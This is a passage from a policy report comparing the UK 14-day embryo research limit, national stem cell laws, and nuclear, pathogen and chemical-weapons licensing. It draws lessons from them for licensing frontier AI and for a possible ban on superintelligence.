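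Like the 1990 limit when it was passed, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that nobody can yet do. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead stop work that companies are already paying for. Even the ban would face pressure from the start, because far more money depends on building superintelligence than ever depended on research on 15-day-old embryos.

Unlike a compute threshold, the 14-day limit also does not go out of date. Human embryos develop the primitive streak at the same age as they did in 1984, so the limit still marks the stage the Warnock committee intended.

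### The proposal for 28 days

The HFEA now wants Parliament to extend the limit from 14 to 28 days. BioNews reported in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a fertility charity's annual conference in 2024. In a statement, the HFEA argued that researchers are increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days and that the results could be valuable, provided that strict regulation continued and the permitted purposes stayed the same. It also mentioned keeping Britain attractive to scientists.

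The choice of 28 days comes from a gap in what scientists can observe. They can study embryos in culture up to day 14, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations from about day 28. They call the fortnight in between the "black box". Several serious problems may begin then, including some miscarriages and conditions such as spina bifida. Thompson hopes that research on this period would explain how such problems start and eventually lead to treatments. Day 28 is also marked by the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord.

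Before the HFEA made its proposal, Montgomery had set out two requirements for changing the limit. Advocates of a change would need a compelling reason to expect important knowledge that scientists could get in no other way. They would also need a new line clear enough to bind the regulator and firm enough to reassure legislators that they were not agreeing to more than they intended. A limit of 28 days is as easy to count as one of 14, so it meets most of the second requirement.

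The scientific case is harder to judge. Researchers have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days, but not reliably, and human embryos develop differently. At the Council's 2016 workshop and in writing from around that time, critics said that scientists had barely begun to study days 7 to 14, and that earlier embryo research had not delivered all its supporters promised. Other sources, such as animals and models grown from stem cells, can provide some of the missing evidence, but each has limits.

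A 28-day limit would also lose some of the justification for the 14-day limit. The Warnock committee noted that the central nervous system begins to appear at around 22 to 23 days. A rudimentary nervous system does not imply an ability to feel pain, but anyone who supported 14 days because it left a safe margin would need a different argument for 28.

Opponents see a slippery slope, because the limit reassured people for decades about where embryo research might lead, and scientists asked to move it soon after it began to restrict them. Chan replies that the limit works like a fence, which lets people look at what lies beyond it before they decide whether to move it. She adds that some slippery slopes lead to good outcomes, such as votes for women and same-sex marriage. The evidence so far favours her side, since Parliament has not changed the limit in 36 years. But there was no pressure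 to change it for the first 26, and the request that eventually came was to double it.

The HFEA's position might also look like capture by the scientists it licenses, but it could equally be a competent regulator's response to useful research that the law prevents. Parliament does not have to decide which explanation is right, because it kept the power to set the limit and the HFEA can only ask for a change.

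### Stability against arbitrariness

People who admire the limit tend to value its stability more than the choice of 14 days. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, praises the rule for being clear and stable and for building public trust, and urges care over any change. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, thinks that the committee's report has held up well and that its model is relevant to other ethically charged science. Chan, who wants the limit to be open to revision, agrees that the exact number of days mattered less than the fact that a legitimate political process had set a limit and backed it with inspection and criminal penalties.

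Critics who call the 14-day limit arbitrary come from opposite sides. Symons reported in *Calls to augment 14-day embryo rule* that Tadeusz Pacholczyk of the National Catholic Bioethics Center thinks the limit was flawed from the beginning and only paid "lip service" to the embryo's moral status. For anyone who believes an embryo is a person, research on day 3 is as wrong as research on day 15. Other critics think an embryo deserves no special protection, so a prison sentence for research on day 15 makes no sense to them. According to Montgomery, both camps see the limit as a tactical truce in a deeper clash of values.

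These critics are right that no fact about embryos makes day 14 uniquely correct. That does not settle whether to keep it, because any other limit would be just as arbitrary and would lack 36 years of acceptance. Critics could also call a new compute threshold arbitrary, and it would have no record of acceptance to support it.

### What the public thinks

One of the main arguments for the British system is that the public trusts it. Hopkins Van Mil's *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023) gives some evidence of this. The consultancy recruited 70 people from across the UK, who varied in their knowledge of the subject and included both supporters and opponents of embryo research. Nineteen had experience of developmental conditions, fertility treatment or repeated miscarriage. Nine took part in a pilot, and the other 42 formed two groups from the wider public, one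 in the north and one in the south. All attended a webinar and three workshops, where they questioned scientists, regulators and ethicists.

Most participants had never heard of the HFEA or the 14-day rule. After the HFEA's representatives explained ethics review and licensing, most were highly confident in the system. Their confidence was a response to a good explanation of the law rather than trust they already had. The result is still encouraging, because an unfamiliar regulator could easily have alarmed them.

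Many participants supported some extension of the limit, provided strong regulation continued and the public had a say. Some of them, especially in the southern group, preferred to add three or four days and then review the results. Others, especially in the northern group, favoured 28 days, partly because they thought researchers wanted it. A few participants wanted no change. A few others wanted to abolish the limit or extend it considerably and judge each study on its merits, and some of these worried that a debate in Parliament would politicise the subject.

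The views of seventy people who spent days with specialists do not provide a reliable estimate of national opinion, and the organisers did not give them a fixed set of options to vote on. A research programme in human developmental biology paid for part of the work, so some of the funding came from scientists with an interest in the outcome, although an oversight group that included regulators and charities advised on the work.

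The Nuffield Council has since run a larger exercise as part of its review of the limit. By February 2026, 135 people had joined its community conversations, many of them from groups that medical research tends to neglect. More than 100 others, chosen to reflect the UK population, were about to spend 25 hours in a Citizens' Summit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). In April the organisers reported that the two groups held very similar values. The minutes, published as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), also record advice to include the views of people who would lower or remove the limit. The Council planned to publish the public's views and its own report together in autumn 2026. It says it aims to set out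 the options for government, not to campaign for one.

### A regulator with few powers between yes and no

The HFEA has complained since at least 2022 that the Act gives it too little discretion, mostly over fertility treatment rather than research. One example is mitochondrial donation, which stops mothers from passing on certain serious genetic diseases. The regulations allow only two techniques. If scientists invented a safer third one, the HFEA could not license it until the regulations changed, so a rule meant to protect patients could deny them the best treatment.

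When a clinic proposes a new treatment process, the Act gives the HFEA no explicit options between authorising and refusing it. The HFEA cannot require clinics to offer the treatment only in a research study. If it approves the treatment, it can ask clinics for data over the next two years, but the Act does not let it set standards for that evidence. It sometimes extends the two years while clinics keep using the treatment. The HFEA warned that these limits on its powers could stifle innovation, because a regulator with little control after approval has reason to demand a great deal before it. It suggested a "regulatory sandbox", under which clinics could use a new treatment in a limited, closely monitored setting.

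In June 2026, peers in the House of Lords raised the related problem that many IVF clinics sell extra treatments, known as add-ons, without good evidence that they work. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reported that the HFEA publishes ratings of add-ons but has little power to stop their sale. The Act has no explicit principle of patient protection that the regulator could rely on. The UK has thus for decades had a strict criminal limit on research but weak control of an ordinary commercial practice that affects far more people.

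An AI licensing law could repeat this mistake. A regulator that could only approve or reject a model would have to decide everything before release, but some dangers appear only when many people use a system. The regulator could respond to what it learned if it also had powers to approve a model for a few customers, require particular tests or withdraw permission.

### Embryo models made from stem cells

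The most serious gap in the law concerns stem cell-based embryo models, which may not be embryos. Stem cells can develop into many types of tissue, and under the right conditions they arrange themselves into structures that resemble parts of an embryo. Some models look much like parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, past the legal limit, but they generally lack other parts, such as the region that becomes the brain and the tissues needed for implantation.

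The 14-day rule does not work for stem-cell-based embryo models because they are made without fertilisation, which leaves no day zero to count from. A model may also reach an advanced stage without passing through the earlier ones. In Britain these models fall outside the existing regulatory framework, and since 2024 researchers have had only a voluntary code of practice. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness, as o1-mini showed.

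Parliament foresaw that science might produce something new, so the Act allows regulations to widen the definition of an embryo to include other entities that contain human DNA. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics advises against treating embryo models as embryos, because this would impose rules designed for embryos on research that raises different questions. A similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the work in Australia. The Council would rather Parliament amended the Act to state that models and embryos are distinct, to ban anyone from implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and to create a sandbox where the regulator could try out suitable controls.

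It may be difficult to distinguish embryo models from embryos in law. International guidelines issued in 2016 tried to do so based on whether a structure has the potential to become a human organism. Chan points out that scientists may be unable to tell without letting it develop beyond the stage the limit allows. The models are useful to medicine because they resemble embryos, so as they improve, it will become harder to justify treating them differently.

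## The same research under different national laws

Britain's 14-day limit may have lasted because of its design or because of British politics, and Britain's history alone is not enough to tell which. Other countries had different laws for the same research. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Germany already banned research on embryos. The United States restricted public funding but left privately funded research almost unregulated. Australia passed a statute in 2002 and gave a committee the power to license research, much as Britain had done.

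Scientists usually obtain human embryonic stem cells by taking apart an embryo a few days old, which destroys it. The cells then multiply in the laboratory as a "line" that researchers elsewhere can use for years. A law can therefore treat making a line differently from using one. Germany and the United States both did this, with a calendar date as the limit.

### Germany: a ban with a dated exception

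Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use a human embryo for anything that does not serve its own preservation, so German scientists do not have the 14 days for embryo research that some other countries allow. But the Act did not stop them from importing stem cells already derived from embryos abroad, because the cells are not embryos.

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 generally banned imports of embryonic stem cells but let a federal agency approve research on lines that foreign laboratories had made before 1 January 2002. The cutoff was meant to let German scientists use existing lines without encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos.

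In 2008 the German parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007 to give researchers newer lines. The new date was also in the past, so the same argument applied, but that argument holds only if foreign laboratories do not expect Germany to update the date again. If parliament moved it every few years, a laboratory could derive a line today and reasonably hope to supply German scientists later. Parliament has moved it only once, so laboratories have little reason to expect another change.

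### The United States: limits on money

Since the 1996 budget, Congress has attached the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the health department's yearly funding. The amendment forbids the department to spend the money on creating embryos for research or on research that destroys embryos. It does not forbid the research itself, and Thomson isolated his cells with money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The amendment lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

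The amendment left open whether federal money could pay for work on cells that somebody else had derived. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) describes how federal policy on this changed. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, offered to fund work on stem cell lines, including new ones, if private money had paid to derive them. In April 2001 it cancelled its first meeting to review applications days before it was due to take place, because the new Bush administration wanted to reconsider the policy. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited funding to lines that already existed.

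Bush had said that more than sixty stem cell lines would qualify under his cutoff date, but five years later only 21 did. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to use the results in patients, and a study of nine lines found serious abnormalities as they aged. Congress passed a bill to remove the date, but Bush vetoed it in July 2006. President Obama removed it by executive order in March 2009, although the Dickey–Wicker Amendment still barred federal funding for deriving new lines. Opponents challenged the new policy in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. In *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) were still asking the government to regularize its funding.

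The federal government placed almost no limits on privately funded work, but a scientist who used private money for unapproved stem cell lines and federal money for approved ones had to keep two physically separate laboratories. Among the states, Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose, while California voters in November 2004 approved $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research.

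### Australia: a licence and a broad definition

Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 gives licensing decisions to a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). A team that wants to derive an embryonic stem cell line needs a licence from this committee and approval from an ethics committee, according to hPSCreg, a registry of stem cell lines. In 2006 Parliament allowed research on cloned embryos under licence but kept Australia's 14-day limit. The committee reports to the health minister twice a year, and NHMRC (2025) is its 45th report.

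Fleischer (2024) points out in *'No nameless horrors'*, a prize essay for the Bar Council in London, that Australian law counts an entity as an embryo if it comes from fertilisation or from "any other process that initiates organized development". That wording covers some of the stem cell-based embryo models that fall outside the British Act. German law refers to fertilisation, so on Fleischer's reading it excludes the models. Germany is therefore less strict than Australia about these models, although it is stricter about embryos.

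In October 2020 the Australian committee decided that iBlastoids, which researchers make by reprogramming ordinary body cells, were human embryos under the Act. NHMRC (2023) describes this as interpreting the statute. The committee had to apply a 2002 definition to something that did not exist then, whether or not an iBlastoid deserved the same protection as an embryo.

Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, says in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that such an interpretation has "effectively halted" embryo-model research in Australia. That is too strong if she means all such research, because NHMRC's *Licence 309729 version 5* (2024) allows a team to look for new ways of making iBlastoids and to derive stem cells from them. Much research could still have been lost, since this is only one licence.

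The committee does not treat every model as an embryo. NHMRC advised that researchers making one gastruloid, a model of a later stage of development, would need a licence if they derived their own embryonic stem cells, but not if they bought established lines. It added that some other gastruloids might count as embryos. Cave (2025), in *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures*, agrees with the Nuffield Council that models need their own rules, and would also prepare the law for future structures that replicate an embryo rather than imitate parts of one.

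Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence has to make the same choice as the German and Australian legislators, between narrow and broad wording.

### How far American research fell

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure what Bush's decision did to American science. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list that the NIH had published shortly before the decision. Almost any later work in the field would have to cite at least one of them, so they used citations to measure follow-on research. They compared these papers with 51 important papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. RNAi research also began to grow rapidly in 1998 after an American breakthrough, but the policy did not restrict it.

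The method compares the ratio of American to foreign papers in the two fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories at first produced 100 papers for every 100 from abroad in both fields, and later produced 90 in RNAi but only 45 in stem cells. The fall from 100 to 90 reflects the growth of science in other countries. Without the policy, stem cell research would presumably also have fallen to 90. It fell to 45, half that level, so the estimated effect of the policy is a 50 per cent reduction.

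The real estimates were falls of about 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002–2003 and 29 per cent in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The August 2001 policy can explain little of that year's fall, because Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between the start of a project and its publication. They attribute the fall to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election. That is plausible for the later part of 2001, but many papers published early in the year must have come from projects that began before the election, so either something else contributed or RNAi is an imperfect comparison.

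RNAi research was growing much faster, with papers citing its core articles rising from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. If American laboratories joined that boom unusually quickly, the comparison would exaggerate the damage to stem cell research. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, the only clear American decline was in 2002–2003. They put less weight on this test because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. But switching should have made the decline look larger, unless the policy also held back the other stem cell work.

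*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) instead found no significant overall effect of the policy, based on 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed 34 per cent of these papers, the same as their share of RNAi research and more than their 29 per cent share of other stem cell research over the same years.

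These results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the total mostly reflects the period when American research was recovering. Vakili and colleagues also saw a lag in the early 2000s. The policy most likely did real damage for two or three years, and then American scientists found ways around it.

### Who recovered, and who moved

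Rich universities recovered first. Output from the top 25 American universities was about 33 per cent below the expected level on average, compared with 46 per cent at other institutions. The top universities had almost fully recovered soon after 2003, while the others still had not by 2007. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005. It seems to have helped later, since from about 2007 publications rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did.

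Foreign partners also helped American researchers. Furman and colleagues found that papers by Americans working with foreign scientists fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone declined more. According to Vakili and colleagues, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, but only 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields.

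Some of American scientists' preference for partners in more permissive countries may predate Bush's decision. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, scored the laws of partner countries on a scale where the United States is 2 and a lower number is more permissive. For papers that derived new stem cell lines, the average was 1.50 in 1998–2001 and 1.70 in 2002–2005, but these averages are unreliable because there were only 37 such papers over the whole decade.

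Many people feared that scientists would emigrate. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher, left San Francisco for Britain in 2001 and blamed political uncertainty, though he had made up his mind before Bush announced the policy. In 2005 and 2006 Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists and 1,029 researchers in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists expected to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were especially likely to expect a move.

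An intention to leave is weaker evidence than a move, and most of those who expected to leave did not plan to go abroad. According to the California Stem Cell Report (2006), another article from the same research found that stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical researchers to have received job offers, particularly from other countries. But BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* noted that the foreign offers were too few to support firm conclusions. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive laws helped predict which countries these scientists preferred, although China appealed mainly to those of Chinese descent.

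The addresses on scientists' papers are a better record of who moved. Between 1998 and 2008 they show one rise in moves abroad among human embryonic stem cell researchers, in 2003, which soon reversed and may have been chance. California gained more clearly. Among researchers outside the state who moved to a new city, about 5 per cent chose California in 2003 and 12 per cent in 2006, after its voters had approved the $3 billion.

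Frontier AI companies rely even less than Harvard on federal grants. They pay for their own research, so a limit on those grants would barely slow them.

### Bans and licences compared

Vakili and colleagues also found that the ten countries they classed as restrictive produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25 per cent of papers on RNAi. The table gives the same comparison for individual countries, along with the American decline Furman and colleagues estimated.

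| Country | Instrument | Who can move the line | How often it moved | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Statute with a 14-day limit and a licensing regulator | Parliament | Never | 8% of embryonic stem cell papers, 6% of RNAi papers |
| Germany | Statutory ban on embryo research; cut-off date for imported lines | Parliament | Ban: never. Date: once, in 2008 | 4% of embryonic stem cell papers, 7% of RNAi papers |
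| United States | Yearly budget condition; presidential cut-off date for funding | Congress for the budget condition; the president for the date | Condition: renewed yearly. Date: set in 2001, removed in 2009 | 34% of papers in both fields; a fall of 59% in 2002–2003, with recovery by 2007 |
| Australia | Statute with a 14-day limit and a licensing committee | Parliament; the committee interprets the definition of an embryo | Limit: never. Permitted research: widened in 2006 | 3% of embryonic stem cell papers, 1% of RNAi papers; effect on embryo models unmeasured |

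Germany's share of embryonic stem cell papers was little more than half its share of RNAi papers, while Britain and Australia had larger shares of stem cell papers than of RNAi papers. This fits the idea that a ban suppresses research and a licensing system need not. It is much weaker evidence than the American study because it doesn't compare research before and after a policy change. A country where many people object to embryo research might ban it and also have few scientists who want to do it. Furman and colleagues considered testing the effects of other countries' policies but decided they could not, because they found no sudden change elsewhere that affected enough researchers.

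Classifying countries as restrictive or permissive also takes judgement. Vakili and colleagues put Japan among the restrictive countries, while Furman and colleagues put it among the permissive ones. This affects the comparison because Japan produced 10 per cent of the RNAi papers and only 4 per cent of the stem cell papers. Without Japan, the restrictive group's shares would be roughly 15 per cent for RNAi and 7 per cent for stem cells. There would still be a gap, but its size depends partly on the classification.

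These numbers don't show whether a limit was right. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person would see the missing German papers as the intended result of the ban, while someone waiting for a treatment would see them as a loss. But a paper is a long way from a cure, and scientists may find another route. In 2006, for example, researchers in Kyoto reprogrammed adult mouse cells into cells with many of the abilities of embryonic ones, without using embryos, and they soon did the same with human cells.

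A limit in one country can also encourage research in another. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people called regenerative medicine a strategic opportunity because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. The German law could still achieve much of its purpose, which was to keep German scientists from encouraging the destruction of embryos. The same effect would be far more damaging to a national ban on superintelligence, because if another country built a system that nobody could control, the people the ban was meant to protect would be in as much danger as everyone else.

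## How licensing bodies have performed in nuclear, pathogen and chemical work

Laws that license work with reactors, dangerous pathogens and nerve agents are a closer comparison for frontier AI than laws on embryo research, because an accident with any of these might kill thousands, while a failed embryo experiment endangers nobody outside the laboratory. The United States has licensed civilian power reactors since 1954 and has controlled who may possess the most dangerous pathogens since 2003. Since 1997, an international treaty has limited how much nerve agent a country may make.

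### How a company gets a reactor licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to build or run a power reactor without a federal licence. Its central standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and a regulator works out the details. The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had to promote nuclear power. Congress ended this conflict of interest in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), run by five commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

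Nearly all the US nuclear plants now running needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. A utility could therefore spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also offered a combined licence that covers both stages, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

The applicant submits a safety analysis of the design and site, and an environmental report. NRC engineers question the company about these, often for years, and publish a safety evaluation. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the safety questions separately. People who live nearby can contest the application before a board of administrative judges. Once the commissioners issue a combined licence, inspectors monitor construction. They must also check the plant against tests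 listed in the licence before the company may load fuel. The licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time.

Only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have completed the combined licensing route. The utility applied in March 2008 and received its licence almost four years later, in February 2012. The reactors were finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the cost rose from roughly $14 billion to about $35 billion. Applications are also expensive, especially for start-ups, whose budgets are far smaller than Vogtle's. NuScale, a start-up that designs small reactors and has not yet sold one, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design for NRC review.

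### Did licensing choke the industry?

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump blamed the NRC for the decline of American nuclear power. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of the reactors authorised since then, only the two at Vogtle have entered commercial operation. Trump also argued that the NRC profits from delay because it charges applicants by the hour. This argument is weak because Congress sets the NRC's budget and its staff gain little from longer reviews, though applicants still have to pay for the extra hours.

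The timing does not fit the main charge very well either. Orders for new reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, the NRC's first year. The oil crisis had caused a recession, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. By the NRC's count, about 100 plants entered the licensing process without completing it, "for various reasons". Then for almost 30 years nobody applied to build a new plant, so the NRC had none to approve.

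Utilities also failed to build many of the reactors that the NRC did approve. The agency issued combined licences for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018. By 2025 utilities had finished two, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and not started the other ten.

Economics and regulation are hard to separate, because safety requirements add to the cost of a reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, and utilities had to rip out and replace finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke down American costs over five decades. "Soft" costs, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation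 after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that they became cheaper over time. Korean utilities built the same few designs repeatedly.

Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, mostly by changing requirements midway through construction, but the wait for a licence was not the main reason companies stopped building them. To the extent that regulation stopped construction, it caused deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009, mainly by replacing coal. People blame a regulator for a meltdown but rarely for deaths from the coal plant that ran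 instead, so it has reason to be too cautious.

### The safety record, and a regulator that gave way

No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. The Three Mile Island accident melted about half of the reactor's core, but the containment held and most studies have found no detectable effect on health. It is difficult to say how much of this record is due to licensing, because utilities have their own reasons to protect a multi-billion-dollar plant and serious accidents are rare enough that luck matters.

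In 2001 the NRC suspected that the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio might have dangerous cracks, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the company money.

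This regulator was captured even though it had expert engineers, a clear legal duty and no official role in promoting the industry. Capture was worse in Japan, where a parliamentary commission blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

### Faster decisions since 2024

Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, instructing it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. For a combined licence at or next to an existing plant, the NRC should finish its safety and environmental reviews in 18 months and decide within 25 months "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports new reactors, reported that the NRC had completed the procedures for this by December 2025. The Act also cuts fees for developers of advanced reactors.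 Utility Dive reported that one developer, Oklo, told investors and the public the changes could halve its hourly licensing costs, though Oklo had an interest in making that estimate.

Trump's order of May 2025 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on keeping an old one running. If the NRC missed a deadline, it would lose fees, but the applicant would not automatically get a licence. If the 18-month limit had applied to Vogtle, it would have shortened the sixteen-year project by a little over two years.

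The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent much of 2026 rewriting its rules. In March it approved Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors in preparation since 2020. In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from demonstration reactors run by the energy and defence departments. New rules for contested hearings apply from 3 December. The NRC says these hearings often took years, and it now expects to finish most of them in about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

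One of these reforms, Part 53, moves from rules toward standards. Applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and show that their design meets them, while the older routes prescribe more of the engineering (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). For radiation, Trump wants the NRC to consider the opposite change, replacing a standard with fixed numbers. Plants have long had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", and a company can never be sure it has done enough to meet that standard.

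The NRC is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Trump dismissed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the role of its outside safety committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Nobody will know for years whether safety has suffered. But it is already clear that a president can change a licensing body a great deal without repealing the statute behind it, and anyone designing an AI regulator should take that into account.

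### Licensing by a list of pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed a law to control dangerous germs and toxins, which it called select agents. The law requires the health and agriculture secretaries to list these agents in regulations and review the lists every two years. This sets a clear legal limit that officials can change without Congress. The lists include the Ebola virus, anthrax, smallpox, the toxin ricin, and animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth.

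The Federal Select Agent Program, which the two departments run jointly, enforces the list. A laboratory's application describes its rooms, its staff, the agents it wants and the work it plans. Inspectors visit before the laboratory receives a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The laboratory needs separate approval to move an agent to another laboratory or to do a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors would use against it.

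At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered sites, down from 291 in 2015, and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents. That year it carried out 196 inspections, turned away 18 people after FBI checks, and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Its inspectors also report quickly, taking an average of 19 working days to issue a final report in 2025.

Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, none of which caused illness. A "release" includes any occupational exposure, such as an animal biting a researcher. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. These laboratories are mostly in places such as hospitals, where a technician may open a patient's sample without knowing that it contains a select agent. There were no thefts and nine reported losses,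 nearly all of them errors in record keeping.

According to the US select agent programme, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public since 2003. That record depends on which strains count as select agents. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a scientist at the University of Chicago, died after working with a weakened strain of plague that the programme had judged safe and excluded from its rules. The strain could not easily take up iron, but he had an undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body.

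Inspections have missed serious problems too. Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the government found out only after a campaign group asked the university for its records. For more than a decade, a US Army laboratory in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it believed were dead. By the time the error was discovered in 2015, nearly 200 laboratories had received live spores. Counting vials would not have revealed the error, because the records described their contents wrongly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that the inspection programme was not fully independent, because the departments that run it also own laboratories that it inspects.

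The rules seem to have made research more expensive without stopping it. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the law. More scientists published more papers after 2002, helped by a surge in federal money, but each paper cost two to five times as much in grants. Some of that increase may reflect spending on new buildings and security that had not yet led to papers. Registration can also be slow. Of the seven new sites approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019, although applicants who are still building their laboratories cause some of the delay.

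### What the list misses

A list can include only known organisms. The virus that causes SARS appeared in late 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries, but officials did not add it to the list until October 2012. Its relative SARS-CoV-2, which caused the Covid-19 pandemic, was still not listed at the end of 2024, so a laboratory could keep it without registering. The reason was partly practical, since making every hospital with a Covid patient register would have achieved little. Officials instead listed hybrids of the two viruses, which a laboratory would have to make deliberately.

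Synthetic biology makes it harder to control dangerous pathogens by listing them. In 2018 a Canadian team published its method for building the extinct horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought by mail. Horsepox was not on the American list and is not thought to be dangerous to people, but it is closely related to smallpox. A scientist could also alter a harmless, unlisted virus until it became dangerous. Federal policy on gain-of-function research is meant to address this by basing oversight on what an experiment might produce, and it has relied on executive guidance.

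An AI law that listed dangerous abilities would have the same weakness, because it would leave out any that nobody had thought of.

### Chemical weapons: a number backed by a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, deals with this weakness better than the pathogen law. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous substances, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets an exact limit on how much of these a country may have, and allows them only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection, such as testing gas masks.

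| Where | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yearly declarations |
| One main facility | Within the national tonne; no reaction vessel over 100 litres | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One other facility, for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
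| Other approved facilities, for research, medicine or drug-making | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
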